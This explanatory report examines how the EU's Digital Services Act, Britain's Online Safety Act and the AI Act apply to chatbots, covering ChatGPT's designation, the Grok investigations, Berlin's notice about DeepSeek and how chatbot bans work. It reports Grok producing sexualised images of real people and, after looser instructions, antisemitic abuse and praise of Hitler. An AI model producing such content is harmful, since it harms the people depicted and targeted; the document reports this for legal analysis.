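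On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI (which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence) and related companies under consumer-protection law. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were false or misleading because people could still make sexualised images on the website and app, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replied that sexual images of children and nonconsensual images of real people have no place on Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

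The three governments that blocked Grok had accepted assurances from the same companies by the start of February. Each kept the right to act again, but none is known to have done so by December 2026, even after the findings by Reuters and *WIRED*. Malaysia's legal action has no known outcome, and the tests Indonesia promised have no known published results.

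## Which chatbots do platform laws cover?

Indonesia blocked Grok under a regulation that applies to online services in general. The EU's DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act impose much more detailed duties, but only on services that meet certain definitions, which chatbots fit awkwardly. The EU adopted the DSA on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The DSA's drafters had in mind services that store, spread or index what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers.

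This affects who is responsible. If someone posts a libel on a social network, the network did not write it, and under the DSA it is generally not liable unless it knows about it and fails to act. Many of the network's other duties follow from the same idea, such as letting people report illegal posts and telling users why it removed theirs. When a chatbot invents a libel in a private conversation, no other user wrote it and there is no post to remove.

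### Three definitions

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) distinguishes these kinds of service:

- A hosting service stores information that a user has provided, at the user's request.
- An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public at the user's request.
- An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and returns results in any format.

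"The public" here means a potentially unlimited number of people. A service is not an online platform if publishing is only a minor feature that cannot work without the rest of the service, according to Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*.

If someone uploads a contract to a chatbot that cannot search the web and asks for a summary, the developer may count as a host for the file, the prompt and the saved conversation. But the user did not provide the summary and nobody else sees it, so the service is neither an online platform nor a search engine, and the DSA imposes few duties on it. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services, so the company apparently accepts that ChatGPT is partly a host. ChatGPT also lets users share a conversation through a link, which looks more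 like publishing, but OpenAI could argue that this is a minor feature.

A chatbot that searches the web is much closer to a search engine. People can ask it about anything, it can draw on almost any website, and the words "in any format" could include an answer in prose. Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, said that the DSA was not written with ChatGPT in mind but that its wording fits, according to Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*.

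The main objection is that the DSA treats search engines as intermediaries, while a chatbot that composes an answer does more than connect a reader with someone else's page. This objection has weakened since 2022 because Google now also puts AI-written summaries above its search results.

A chatbot that posts on a social network is easier to classify under these laws. X is an online platform, and anyone can read what Grok's account posts there. A user requests each image that Grok posts, and other users can repost it, though X could argue that the posts are not information from a user because its own chatbot writes them. The largest platforms must also address risks from the design of their service, regardless of who wrote a post.

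### What a designated service must do

Under Article 34, a designated company's yearly assessment must cover the systemic risks that arise from the design of its service, from "related systems" and from the way people use them. The company must also assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on those risks before launching it. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
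- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of children;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to minors, public health, and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence.

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds. Its examples include changing a service's design, testing its algorithms, checking users' ages and labelling realistic fake images. A chatbot developer might delay a new function until it has passed tests, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

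The company does not have to remove every risk, and it must consider how its measures affect people's rights. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about an election would spread fewer falsehoods but would also keep accurate information from voters.

The company writes the assessment itself, so it matters who checks it. Independent auditors must examine the company's compliance every year, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the company chooses them. The Commission can also demand data and explanations of how the algorithms work.

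Outside researchers who have passed an official vetting procedure can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others may collect publicly accessible data from the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using the first option to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

The second route will probably reveal less about a chatbot than about a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. The first route can be difficult too. Germany's DSA authority had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the researchers withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

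### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold for designation. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT immediately. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might fall under the DSA but that officials had to examine this "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. The Commission also suggested that the law could cover a model built into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

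The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, OpenAI was by then reporting an average of 159.1 million monthly users for the six months to March. That is about three and a half times the threshold. The only other search engines on the Commission's list were Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million users, and Google Search, with 364 million. OpenAI has since reported 185.6 million for the six months to September.

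These figures come from the companies themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing their methods. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, so its total number of EU users must be higher.

The European Commission reasoned in its full announcement that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to people's prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". Olaizola Rosenblat writes that OpenAI did not contest this description. No court is known to have tested it.

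News reports disagree about when the extra duties begin. Stanciuc gives the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* the end of January. The European Commission allows four months from notification, or "by January 2027".

#### All of ChatGPT, or only search?

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but OpenAI's response referred only to search. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements. If the designation covers only search, OpenAI could leave much of what people do with ChatGPT out of its risk assessment.

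Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to stop eating, and it answers without searching the web. This is plainly a risk to a minor's health, but on the narrow reading the assessment doesn't cover it because no search took place. It would cover her request for a diet if ChatGPT consulted three websites to answer.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. The comparison could help OpenAI because it suggests that the Commission can name a whole app while applying the duties to only one part.

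They also offer two arguments for a broader reading. The first is that Article 34 covers related systems, which may include the chat function. The second is that even if the chat function is not a related system, the same general-purpose model writes the answers that draw on search results, so an assessment of search has to consider how OpenAI trained and designed that model.

The broader reading seems more practical. ChatGPT now searches the web automatically when a question needs it, so under a narrower reading, users' protection could change from one message to the next without their choosing it. The Commission has also left the broader reading open by stating that it can investigate the functions behind a designated service and "any related system". But it has not said publicly that the chat function is such a system. OpenAI's first assessment may show how the company interprets the term.

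#### Rules that fit a chatbot badly

Several of the DSA's other duties are written for services that show a list of results or posts. A designated service that uses software to select or rank what people see (a recommender system) must offer at least one version of it that does not rely on profiling. ChatGPT instead blends the sources it selects into a single answer. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI might comply by letting users turn off ChatGPT's memory between conversations. But even with memory off, someone may reveal an illness, a job and a political opinion in one conversation, and ChatGPT will use these details in its next answer.

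Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. Designated services must publish a searchable archive of their advertisements, including the main criteria used to target them at particular groups. OpenAI lets advertisers describe the conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. It could argue that these "context hints" describe conversations rather than groups of people, and leave them out of the archive. The public could not then see whether a firm had asked to advertise beside conversations about depression, for example. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to settle the point in guidelines.

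The designation may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. That law lists search engines among the services it regulates, but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually come under it, although OpenAI would have to meet a stricter test than the DSA's user threshold.

### Grok inside X and outside it

X has been a designated platform since 2023, but the Commission has not designated Grok's own website and app.

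X has published three yearly risk reports under the DSA, and none mentions Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that this breached the law. She examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in both cases. She points out that if a platform can choose which of its functions to analyse, the most dangerous one may never appear in its reports.

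She also criticises the content of X's reports, which treat the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and limiting their access to the platform. One report calls the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" on the grounds that X has it under control. Age checks would not protect a child who has no X account but whose photograph someone else uploads to Grok.

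X is not known to have published a detailed legal answer, but it could make two arguments. The first is that it introduced the feature for altering photographs on 29 December 2025, so a report written earlier could hardly have analysed what people did with it. This does not explain why the reports left out Grok altogether, when X had offered it since late 2023. X also had to assess any function likely to have a critical impact before launching it, and a tool that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph and post the result appears to be such a function.

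The other argument is that xAI, a different company, develops Grok. This is somewhat persuasive for Grok's own website and app, which people can use without visiting X. The DSA does not define "related system", and a common owner and a common model may not be enough to make one service part of another. The argument is much weaker for the chatbot embedded in X, because X chose to offer Grok to its users and distributed the images from its own servers.

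The Commission appears to agree with Vergnolle about the embedded version of Grok. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and that X will have to submit a special risk report on Grok's functions. This does not settle whether platform law also covers Grok's own website and app.

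The Commission also could not easily designate Grok's website and app separately. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in the last quarter of 2025. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of those users would have had to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold. The website and app may still count as an ordinary search engine under the DSA because Grok can search the web, but smaller search engines do not have to assess systemic risks. So the website and app probably face weaker rules, even though they produced more graphic images than Grok did on X.

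### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also defines its scope by type of service, but its categories are different. It covers services on which users can encounter content from other users, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Its basic duties on illegal content have no user threshold like the DSA's 45 million, so even a small forum has to assess its risks.

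If a user shares an AI-generated image on a social network, the Act treats it exactly like content that a person made, according to Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms*. A chatbot falls outside the Act if all of the following are true:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

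Even a chatbot that meets none of these conditions may escape the most important duties. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that it could investigate how X handled Grok's images, but not how Grok's own service created illegal ones. Making an image for one person does not share it with other users or count as returning a search result. Ofcom could still consider whether the service needed age checks for pornography, but these keep children from seeing such images without protecting the people in them.

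Later in February 2026, the British government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would end the odd situation in which a company has more duties if its chatbot can search the web, even if a version without search gives the same dangerous advice.

#### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. When X announced new limits on Grok's account, Ofcom welcomed them but continued the investigation, according to the 15 January update to its announcement of the case (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation is into X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, and concerns four duties: to assess the risk of illegal content, to protect users from it, to assess the risks to children, and to protect children from harmful content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

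The clearest result so far is on age checks. Ofcom found that some people who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its systems to block this material for under-18s and anyone who had not proved their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is an improvement for children who use X, but it is a separate issue from Grok's undressing of people in photographs.

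On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's handling of illegal content and its systems for reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom also said the case had moved to the phase in which it would decide whether X had broken the law. As of December 2026, eleven months after the scandal, there is no known ruling on whether X should have prevented the images, even though X plainly falls under the Act.

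### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that develop, sell or use them, so it can cover a chatbot that does not resemble a social network or a search engine. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 added a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent ("nudify" systems). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

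The AI Act's ban depends on what a system does, so it avoids most of the disputes over Grok under the DSA. Those disputes concern whether someone made an image through Grok's account on X or through its separate app, how many EU users the app has, and whether it is a related system of X. A small app that nobody has designated under the DSA can break the ban, even if the user never shows the picture to anyone. The Amsterdam court had to rely on data protection and tort law to reach a similar result, and its order bound only the companies in that case.

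Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule. She argues that X's duties under the DSA should already have prevented the scandal, and that the Commission would do better to enforce them vigorously. This is persuasive for Grok inside X, where the Commission had the power to act and had not finished its case after ten months. Her argument is weaker for Grok's own website and app, and for the many small nudification apps, because the systemic risk duties apply only to designated services, which these were not.

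However, the ban covers only one kind of harm. It does not apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve herself or falsely accuses someone of a crime. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but under the DSA such answers still raise the question of whether a private chat is part of a search engine.

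## What happens after an authority reports a chatbot under the Digital Services Act?

In the summer of 2025, two European authorities used the DSA to report chatbots that they could not easily act against on their own. On 27 June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Google reportedly refused to remove it. On 9 July, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate Grok. The Commission opened a case 201 days later, after Grok had caused a second scandal, and had not reached a decision by December 2026.

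### Poland's complaint about Grok

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Its new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. By the following Tuesday, Grok was posting abuse in Polish about Prime Minister Donald Tusk, his main rival Jarosław Kaczyński and the late Pope John Paul II. It also spread the conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control the media, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

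Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital minister and a deputy prime minister, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. He asked the Commission to investigate an alleged DSA breach and take "all necessary measures" to protect people's fundamental rights, according to Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. He complained of Grok's "erratic replies full of swear words", many of which he considered defamatory, heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* reported. His most serious allegation was that Grok's new instructions had caused the harm "by design".

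The DSA does not forbid rude chatbots, but it requires X to assess the risks that arise from the design of its service. X can hardly call the result unforeseeable if someone deliberately tells a chatbot to be less careful.

Gawkowski also warned that Poland could ban X, but the DSA did not give him that power. Under the law, he could do little more than ask others to act, because only the Commission can enforce the systemic risk duties against the largest platforms, and X's EU company is in Ireland.

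Each EU country must appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that supervises online services. A coordinator that suspects a very large platform of breaching its risk duties can send the Commission a reasoned request to assess the matter, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. It can do the same for systemic breaches of the DSA's other rules that seriously affect users in its country. A minister's letter has no formal status in this procedure.

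Poland had only a temporary coordinator at the time. The deadline for appointing one was February 2024, but the Polish government didn't give the job to the head of its telecommunications regulator, UKE, until May 2025. UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator* lists six powers that come with the appointment, such as receiving information about Commission decisions and taking part in the coordinators' European board, but not the power to send the Commission a formal request. The Commission has begun infringement proceedings against Poland, according to Pulse-Z's *Legal Gaps in Oversight*.

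In early January 2026, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, refused to sign a bill that would have put the DSA into Polish law. The bill would also have let Polish authorities order platforms to remove illegal content, which Nawrocki called "administrative censorship". The government then prepared two separate bills to replace it.

A formal request would probably have made little difference to the Grok case. A coordinator can only ask the Commission to assess a matter, the DSA sets no deadline for opening a case, and the Commission can act on its own initiative. A formal request must set out facts and reasons, which helps when evidence is hard to find, but Grok's posts were public.

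The day after Gawkowski's letter, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had arrived and promised a reply "in due course". *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also said X had to assess the risks Grok posed because Grok was part of X. The Commission took a position on the main legal question within a day, but did not open a case for another six months.

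### The steps between a complaint and a fine

The Commission does not have to take all of these steps, and it can end a case early if the company offers satisfactory changes.

| Step | What happens | Grok case by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission asks the company for facts and documents, even before opening a case | Sent on 19 September 2025 |
| Retention order | The company must keep documents that may be evidence | Issued in January 2026 |
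| Opening of proceedings | The Commission takes over the suspected breaches from national authorities | 26 January 2026 |
| Interim measures | In urgent cases, the Commission orders temporary changes before it has finished investigating | None known |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission sets out its provisional case, and the company may see the file and reply | None known |
| Commitments | The company offers changes, which the Commission can make binding | None known |
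| Decision | The Commission finds a breach and can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | None known |
| Restriction of access | A court temporarily cuts off the service | None known |

The September request included questions about Grok's mid-year antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. In November 2025, Regnier called Grok's output "appalling", but the Commission was still only "in touch" with X, as Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025) reported. In early January, X answered a request about Grok's Holocaust denial, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. That request may have been the September one or a later one.

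The retention order expires at the end of 2026, so the Commission will presumably have to extend it if it wants X to keep its records about Grok while the case continues.

#### Interim measures

The Commission can impose interim measures if users could suffer serious damage while it investigates. It needs only provisional evidence of a breach, and the measures last for a fixed, renewable period. When it opened the Grok case, the Commission said it might impose them "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to X, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission saw no need for them at the time because X had repeatedly tried to fix its filters.

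Sometimes the threat of interim measures is enough to make a company change its product. On 22 April 2024 the European Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose such measures over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and in August the Commission made the company's commitments binding. The case took 105 days, by far the shortest on the Commission's list of DSA cases, last updated on 6 November 2026. TikTok could give up the rewards without changing its main service. Grok's photo-editing feature on X was also new and separable, but X had already limited it before the Commission opened its case.

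The strongest argument for interim measures came in March 2026, with the sexualised video that Offlimits obtained from Grok for the Amsterdam case. But the Commission's case concerns only the version of Grok inside X, which the companies said had refused the same prompts.

#### Cutting off access

In January 2026, the Irish Labour Party (2026) argued in a letter to the Commission that persistent breaches of the DSA could justify suspending access to X throughout the EU. The DSA does allow this, but only after several other steps:

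1. The Commission has used all its other powers, the breach continues, and it causes serious harm that no other law can prevent.
2. The Commission asks the coordinator in the company's home country to act. For X, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The coordinator tells the company's management to adopt a plan to end the breach.
4. If this fails, and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks. The court can allow extensions.

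Child sexual abuse images might meet the condition in the last step, but insults against Polish politicians almost certainly would not. The Commission had not even reached preliminary findings on Grok by December 2026, so a suspension of X under the DSA was a long way off. Indonesia, by contrast, blocked Grok three days after its communications ministry announced an investigation.

### How much of Poland's complaint did the Commission take up?

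Gawkowski said the Commission had opened its investigation at Poland's request, according to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*. The Polish complaint may well have prompted the September questions about antisemitism. But the sexualised images that dominated the Commission's January 2026 announcement did not exist when Gawkowski wrote his letter.

The European Commission's summary of the case lists manipulated sexual images, possible child sexual abuse material, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It does not mention antisemitism, defamation or abuse of politicians. The Commission's longer announcement mentions antisemitic content only as background, in connection with the September request.

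Some of the complaint may still fall within the investigation. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk that Grok would spread illegal content, and it cites the sexual images as one example. Several EU countries criminalize Holocaust denial or incitement to hatred, so the Commission could include some of the July posts without opening another case. Swearing at Tusk or Kaczyński would be harder to include because it may be legal.

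Poland's allegation that the harm was "by design" fits the case less easily. The duty to report on risks before a launch applies to new functions, and X could argue that a few new lines in a chatbot's instructions are not a new function, even though they changed Grok's posts within days. If the Commission accepted that argument, a company could make its chatbot much more dangerous without having to cover the risks until its yearly assessment.

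Vergnolle's argument about the sexual images is close to Gawkowski's. She writes that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That would be useful evidence for the Commission, which only has to show that X did not take reasonable and effective measures against the harm, not that anyone wanted it. A team of that size seems far too small for a chatbot with tens of millions of users.

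The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts, because X was switching to a recommendation system based on Grok. That system helps determine which posts people see, so it could affect people who never use the chatbot. Neither Poland's complaint nor the image scandal was about recommendations.

When the Commission opened the case, national coordinators lost the power to pursue the same suspected breaches under the DSA. Poland therefore could not start a parallel DSA case even if it gave UKE full powers. Other laws remain available, including those the Amsterdam court used.

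In early November 2026, when the Grok case had been open for just over ten months, the Commission's list showed no interim measure, preliminary finding or commitment on Grok, and none is known since. That is a long wait for the people in the pictures, but it is normal under the DSA. Companies that have received preliminary findings got their first about seven to eighteen months after the Commission opened a case.

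Fines take longer. The Commission had imposed three under the DSA by early November. It fined the online marketplace Temu 19 months after opening the case, X after almost 24 months, and AliExpress, another marketplace, after 28 months. At the same pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

Vergnolle sees the Grok case as a test of whether the DSA works at all. If the Commission cannot obtain real consequences over child sexual abuse images, whose illegality is hardly in doubt, she expects it to struggle with more contested harms. Much of Poland's original complaint concerned contested harms.

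### The €120 million fine on X

The Commission has already taken one case against X as far as a fine. It opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first fine under the DSA, and it had nothing to do with Grok. X had broken three transparency rules:

- It sold blue checkmarks in a way that misled users into thinking that it had verified who was behind an account.
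- Its public archive of advertisements did not meet the DSA's requirements.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

These breaches were fairly easy to demonstrate because an official can look at a checkmark or search an archive. The Grok case instead depends on what X knew about a risk and whether its safeguards were good enough. The 2023 proceedings also covered illegal content and the way X recommends posts, but three years later no decision on those subjects is known.

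The fine did not immediately change X's conduct. The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would end its deceptive use of checkmarks, and 90 to submit a plan on its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026. X promised to make the archive easier to search, process researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically.

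The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together, found the proposed changes partly adequate but considered the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X then had six months, until January 2027, to carry it out before an independent audit. If X meets that deadline, researchers will get proper access just over three years after the Commission opened the case.

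#### Resistance from X and Washington

X retaliated two days after the fine by closing the Commission's advertising account, and accused the Commission of exploiting a flaw in X's advertising software. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on "all American tech platforms". The decision was marked as sensitive, and the title page of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) restricts it to people who need to know its contents. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision at the end of January 2026, before the Commission had published it.

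Fabbri also notes that the Commission generally keeps the evidence in its DSA investigations secret. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the lack of public steps in the Grok case since January 2026 means that little has happened or that officials have spent the year collecting documents.

X's parent company, X.AI Holdings, challenged the fine at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. Its eight grounds, which EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises, include these arguments:

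- The company does not provide X, and the Commission never designated it under the DSA.
- The Commission wrongly treated Musk, X.AI Holdings, X Holdings and X's Irish company as a single economic unit.
- The Commission did not properly notify the company of its objections or show it all the evidence.
- The Commission read the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access too broadly.
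- Part of the fine covers a period before the company existed.

The dispute about the corporate group also matters for Grok, because the 6% limit on a fine depends on whose turnover counts. Six percent of X's estimated 2025 advertising revenue of $1.25 billion would be $75 million. Including other income and other companies in the group would raise the limit, perhaps greatly. Kroet noted in 2025 that if the Commission held Musk personally liable, it would also count the revenue of companies such as SpaceX. A ruling that each company is responsible only for itself could make a later fine over Grok much smaller. It would also help X argue that Grok is another company's responsibility.

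On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support the challenge. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that Brett Shumate, a senior official at the department, accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence.

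Shumate's objection is weak as applied to X itself, because X reports 115.1 million monthly users in the EU and runs the platform there through an Irish company. It is stronger for X.AI Holdings, which is based in Nevada and disputes that it provides X. No ruling is known as of December 2026.

The Commission says the dispute will not affect its wider relations with the United States. It has continued to enforce the DSA since the fine, opening the Grok case seven weeks later. But American pressure may make officials more careful, and therefore slower, because if a mistake led the court to annul a decision, the Commission would now be embarrassed diplomatically as well as legally.

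### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, used a much simpler procedure, an Article 16 notice under the DSA, to ask Apple and Google to review the DeepSeek app in their German stores. Anyone can submit such a notice to tell a hosting service about content they consider illegal. They must explain why the content is illegal and exactly where to find it. Kamp's office had no more legal power when using this procedure than a private individual who reports a post.

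Kamp argued that the app provides a service that breaks the GDPR. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an illegal activity, so it can cover the app's store page, even though describing a chatbot is not illegal in itself.

According to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), DeepSeek collects everything users type, along with their chat histories, uploaded files, location and device information. It sends the data to companies in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf. The GDPR allows transfers outside the EU only if the data remain properly protected. The EU has not recognised Chinese law as providing equivalent protection, so DeepSeek needed other safeguards, and Commissioner Kamp said it had not given her office convincing evidence of them. She also said that the Chinese state has access to companies' data and that users lack enforceable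 rights in China.

Kamp's office had first told DeepSeek, on 6 May 2025, to either withdraw the app from the German stores voluntarily, stop the transfers, or make them lawful. DeepSeek did not comply, and seven weeks later the office sent notices to the Irish companies that run the two stores. It coordinated the move with the data protection authorities of three other German states and informed Germany's coordinator for the DSA.

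#### What the stores had to do

The stores had to consider the notice promptly, carefully and objectively, and tell Kamp's office what they had decided. They did not have to remove the app. A store that ignores a notice can lose its legal protection if someone later sues over the content, but only if the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination. A notice about an obvious image of child abuse would meet this test. The one about DeepSeek probably doesn't, because the claim depends on European rules about data transfers and on the powers of the Chinese state.

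In August the app was still available. Google said it did not intend to remove it, and the commissioner's office had heard nothing from Apple, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Google was entitled to refuse if it had considered the notice properly. Apple's silence is harder to defend because the DSA requires a store to give its decision without undue delay. As of December 2026, neither company is known to have made a later decision or to have been penalized for how it handled the notice.

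#### Should an app store decide questions of data protection law?

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* explains why legal scholar Theodore Christakis doubts that DeepSeek committed the breach alleged in Kamp's notice. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, a company outside the EU does not make a "transfer" merely by collecting data directly from people in the EU. DeepSeek may have broken other parts of the GDPR, but the notice relied on the rules about transfers.

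Kamp may have an answer to this, because her office says DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese processors, which is a separate step from collecting it. If those processors are other companies, that step could count as a transfer even though DeepSeek is in China. Whether it does depends on details of DeepSeek's business that Apple and Google may not know, which tends to support Christakis's wider point that the stores are in no position to decide.

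He thinks such notices pressure Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes. They could remove an app to avoid trouble with a regulator, even if the regulator's legal argument was wrong. An app might also disappear in Germany but stay available in France, although both countries apply the same regulation. Because a notice is not an official order, DeepSeek could not challenge it in court as it could a formal decision.

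Apple and Google already decide which apps to accept under their own rules, including privacy rules. That is different from leaving a private company to decide whether a public authority's allegation of a legal breach is correct, especially when the company earns money from its store.

Still, Kamp had few good alternatives. DeepSeek had no EU office that she could fine or inspect, and it did not appear to be obeying Italy's binding order. Apple and Google, however, both have large businesses in Europe and can remove an app in minutes.

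Christakis accepts that regulators need some way to deal with companies like this. He proposes relying on the GDPR whenever a company has an EU office or cooperates. If it has no office and refuses to cooperate, regulators could use Article 9 of the DSA, which covers official orders to act against illegal content. Such an order is binding, but the companies affected can challenge it in court, where a judge would settle the legal question.

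This would be fairer, but Article 9 only sets out what an order must contain and how a service must respond. Another law has to give the authority power to issue the order. The GDPR gives authorities power mainly over those who handle personal data, and an app store does not decide what DeepSeek does with people's prompts. Before Kamp could order Apple or Google to remove the app, she would probably need a clear basis in German law, or a court willing to give the order. She is not known to have tried either route.

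## Do bans keep people from using a chatbot, and what do they cost?

Every method of restricting a chatbot leaves some other way to reach it, so the effect of a ban depends on how many people look for it. If Apple and Google had removed DeepSeek from their German app stores, for example, people in Germany could still have opened its website. The best evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, allowing economists to compare the country with others in Europe.

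### Where access can be cut

| Who cuts access | How | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (geoblocking) | Its servers estimate each visitor's country from their internet address and refuse some countries | Ordinary visits from that country | Visitors who appear to be elsewhere, and other companies' products that use the same model |
| Internet providers | They refuse to look up the chatbot's web address or to carry traffic to it | Visits over an ordinary connection in that country | Connections that pass through another country, and the chatbot inside other services |
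| App stores | They remove the app from their national store | New downloads and usually updates | Installed copies and the website |
| Payment firms | They refuse to process payments to the developer | Subscriptions, and the developer's income from them | Free use, and other ways of paying |
| The host platform | It switches off an embedded chatbot | Use inside that platform | The chatbot's own website and app |

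Geoblocking is the most precise method because the developer controls the service and can close one function while leaving the rest open. The developer can also check more than a user's IP address, such as the country of their payment card. But a government can only use this method if the developer cooperates, whether willingly or for fear of a fine.

Internet providers can block a chatbot without the developer's cooperation, but their filters are less precise. Unrelated websites often share an IP address because the same company hosts them, so a filter on that address can block all of them. Filters also cannot block just one account or function on X, as the Turkish case showed.

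A government can combine methods. To block Grok thoroughly, the Philippines would have needed internet providers to block its website and app, and X to switch off the version built into its platform. Even together, these methods don't affect an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

People usually get around both geoblocking and filters with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country. A government cannot easily forbid VPNs because many companies use them for ordinary security.

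### How many people got round the Italian block?

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured Italians' interest in evading the block. They collected daily figures for 25 EU countries, from 13 March to 7 April 2023, on Google searches about VPNs and on users of Tor, a network that hides people's locations. They used the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block.

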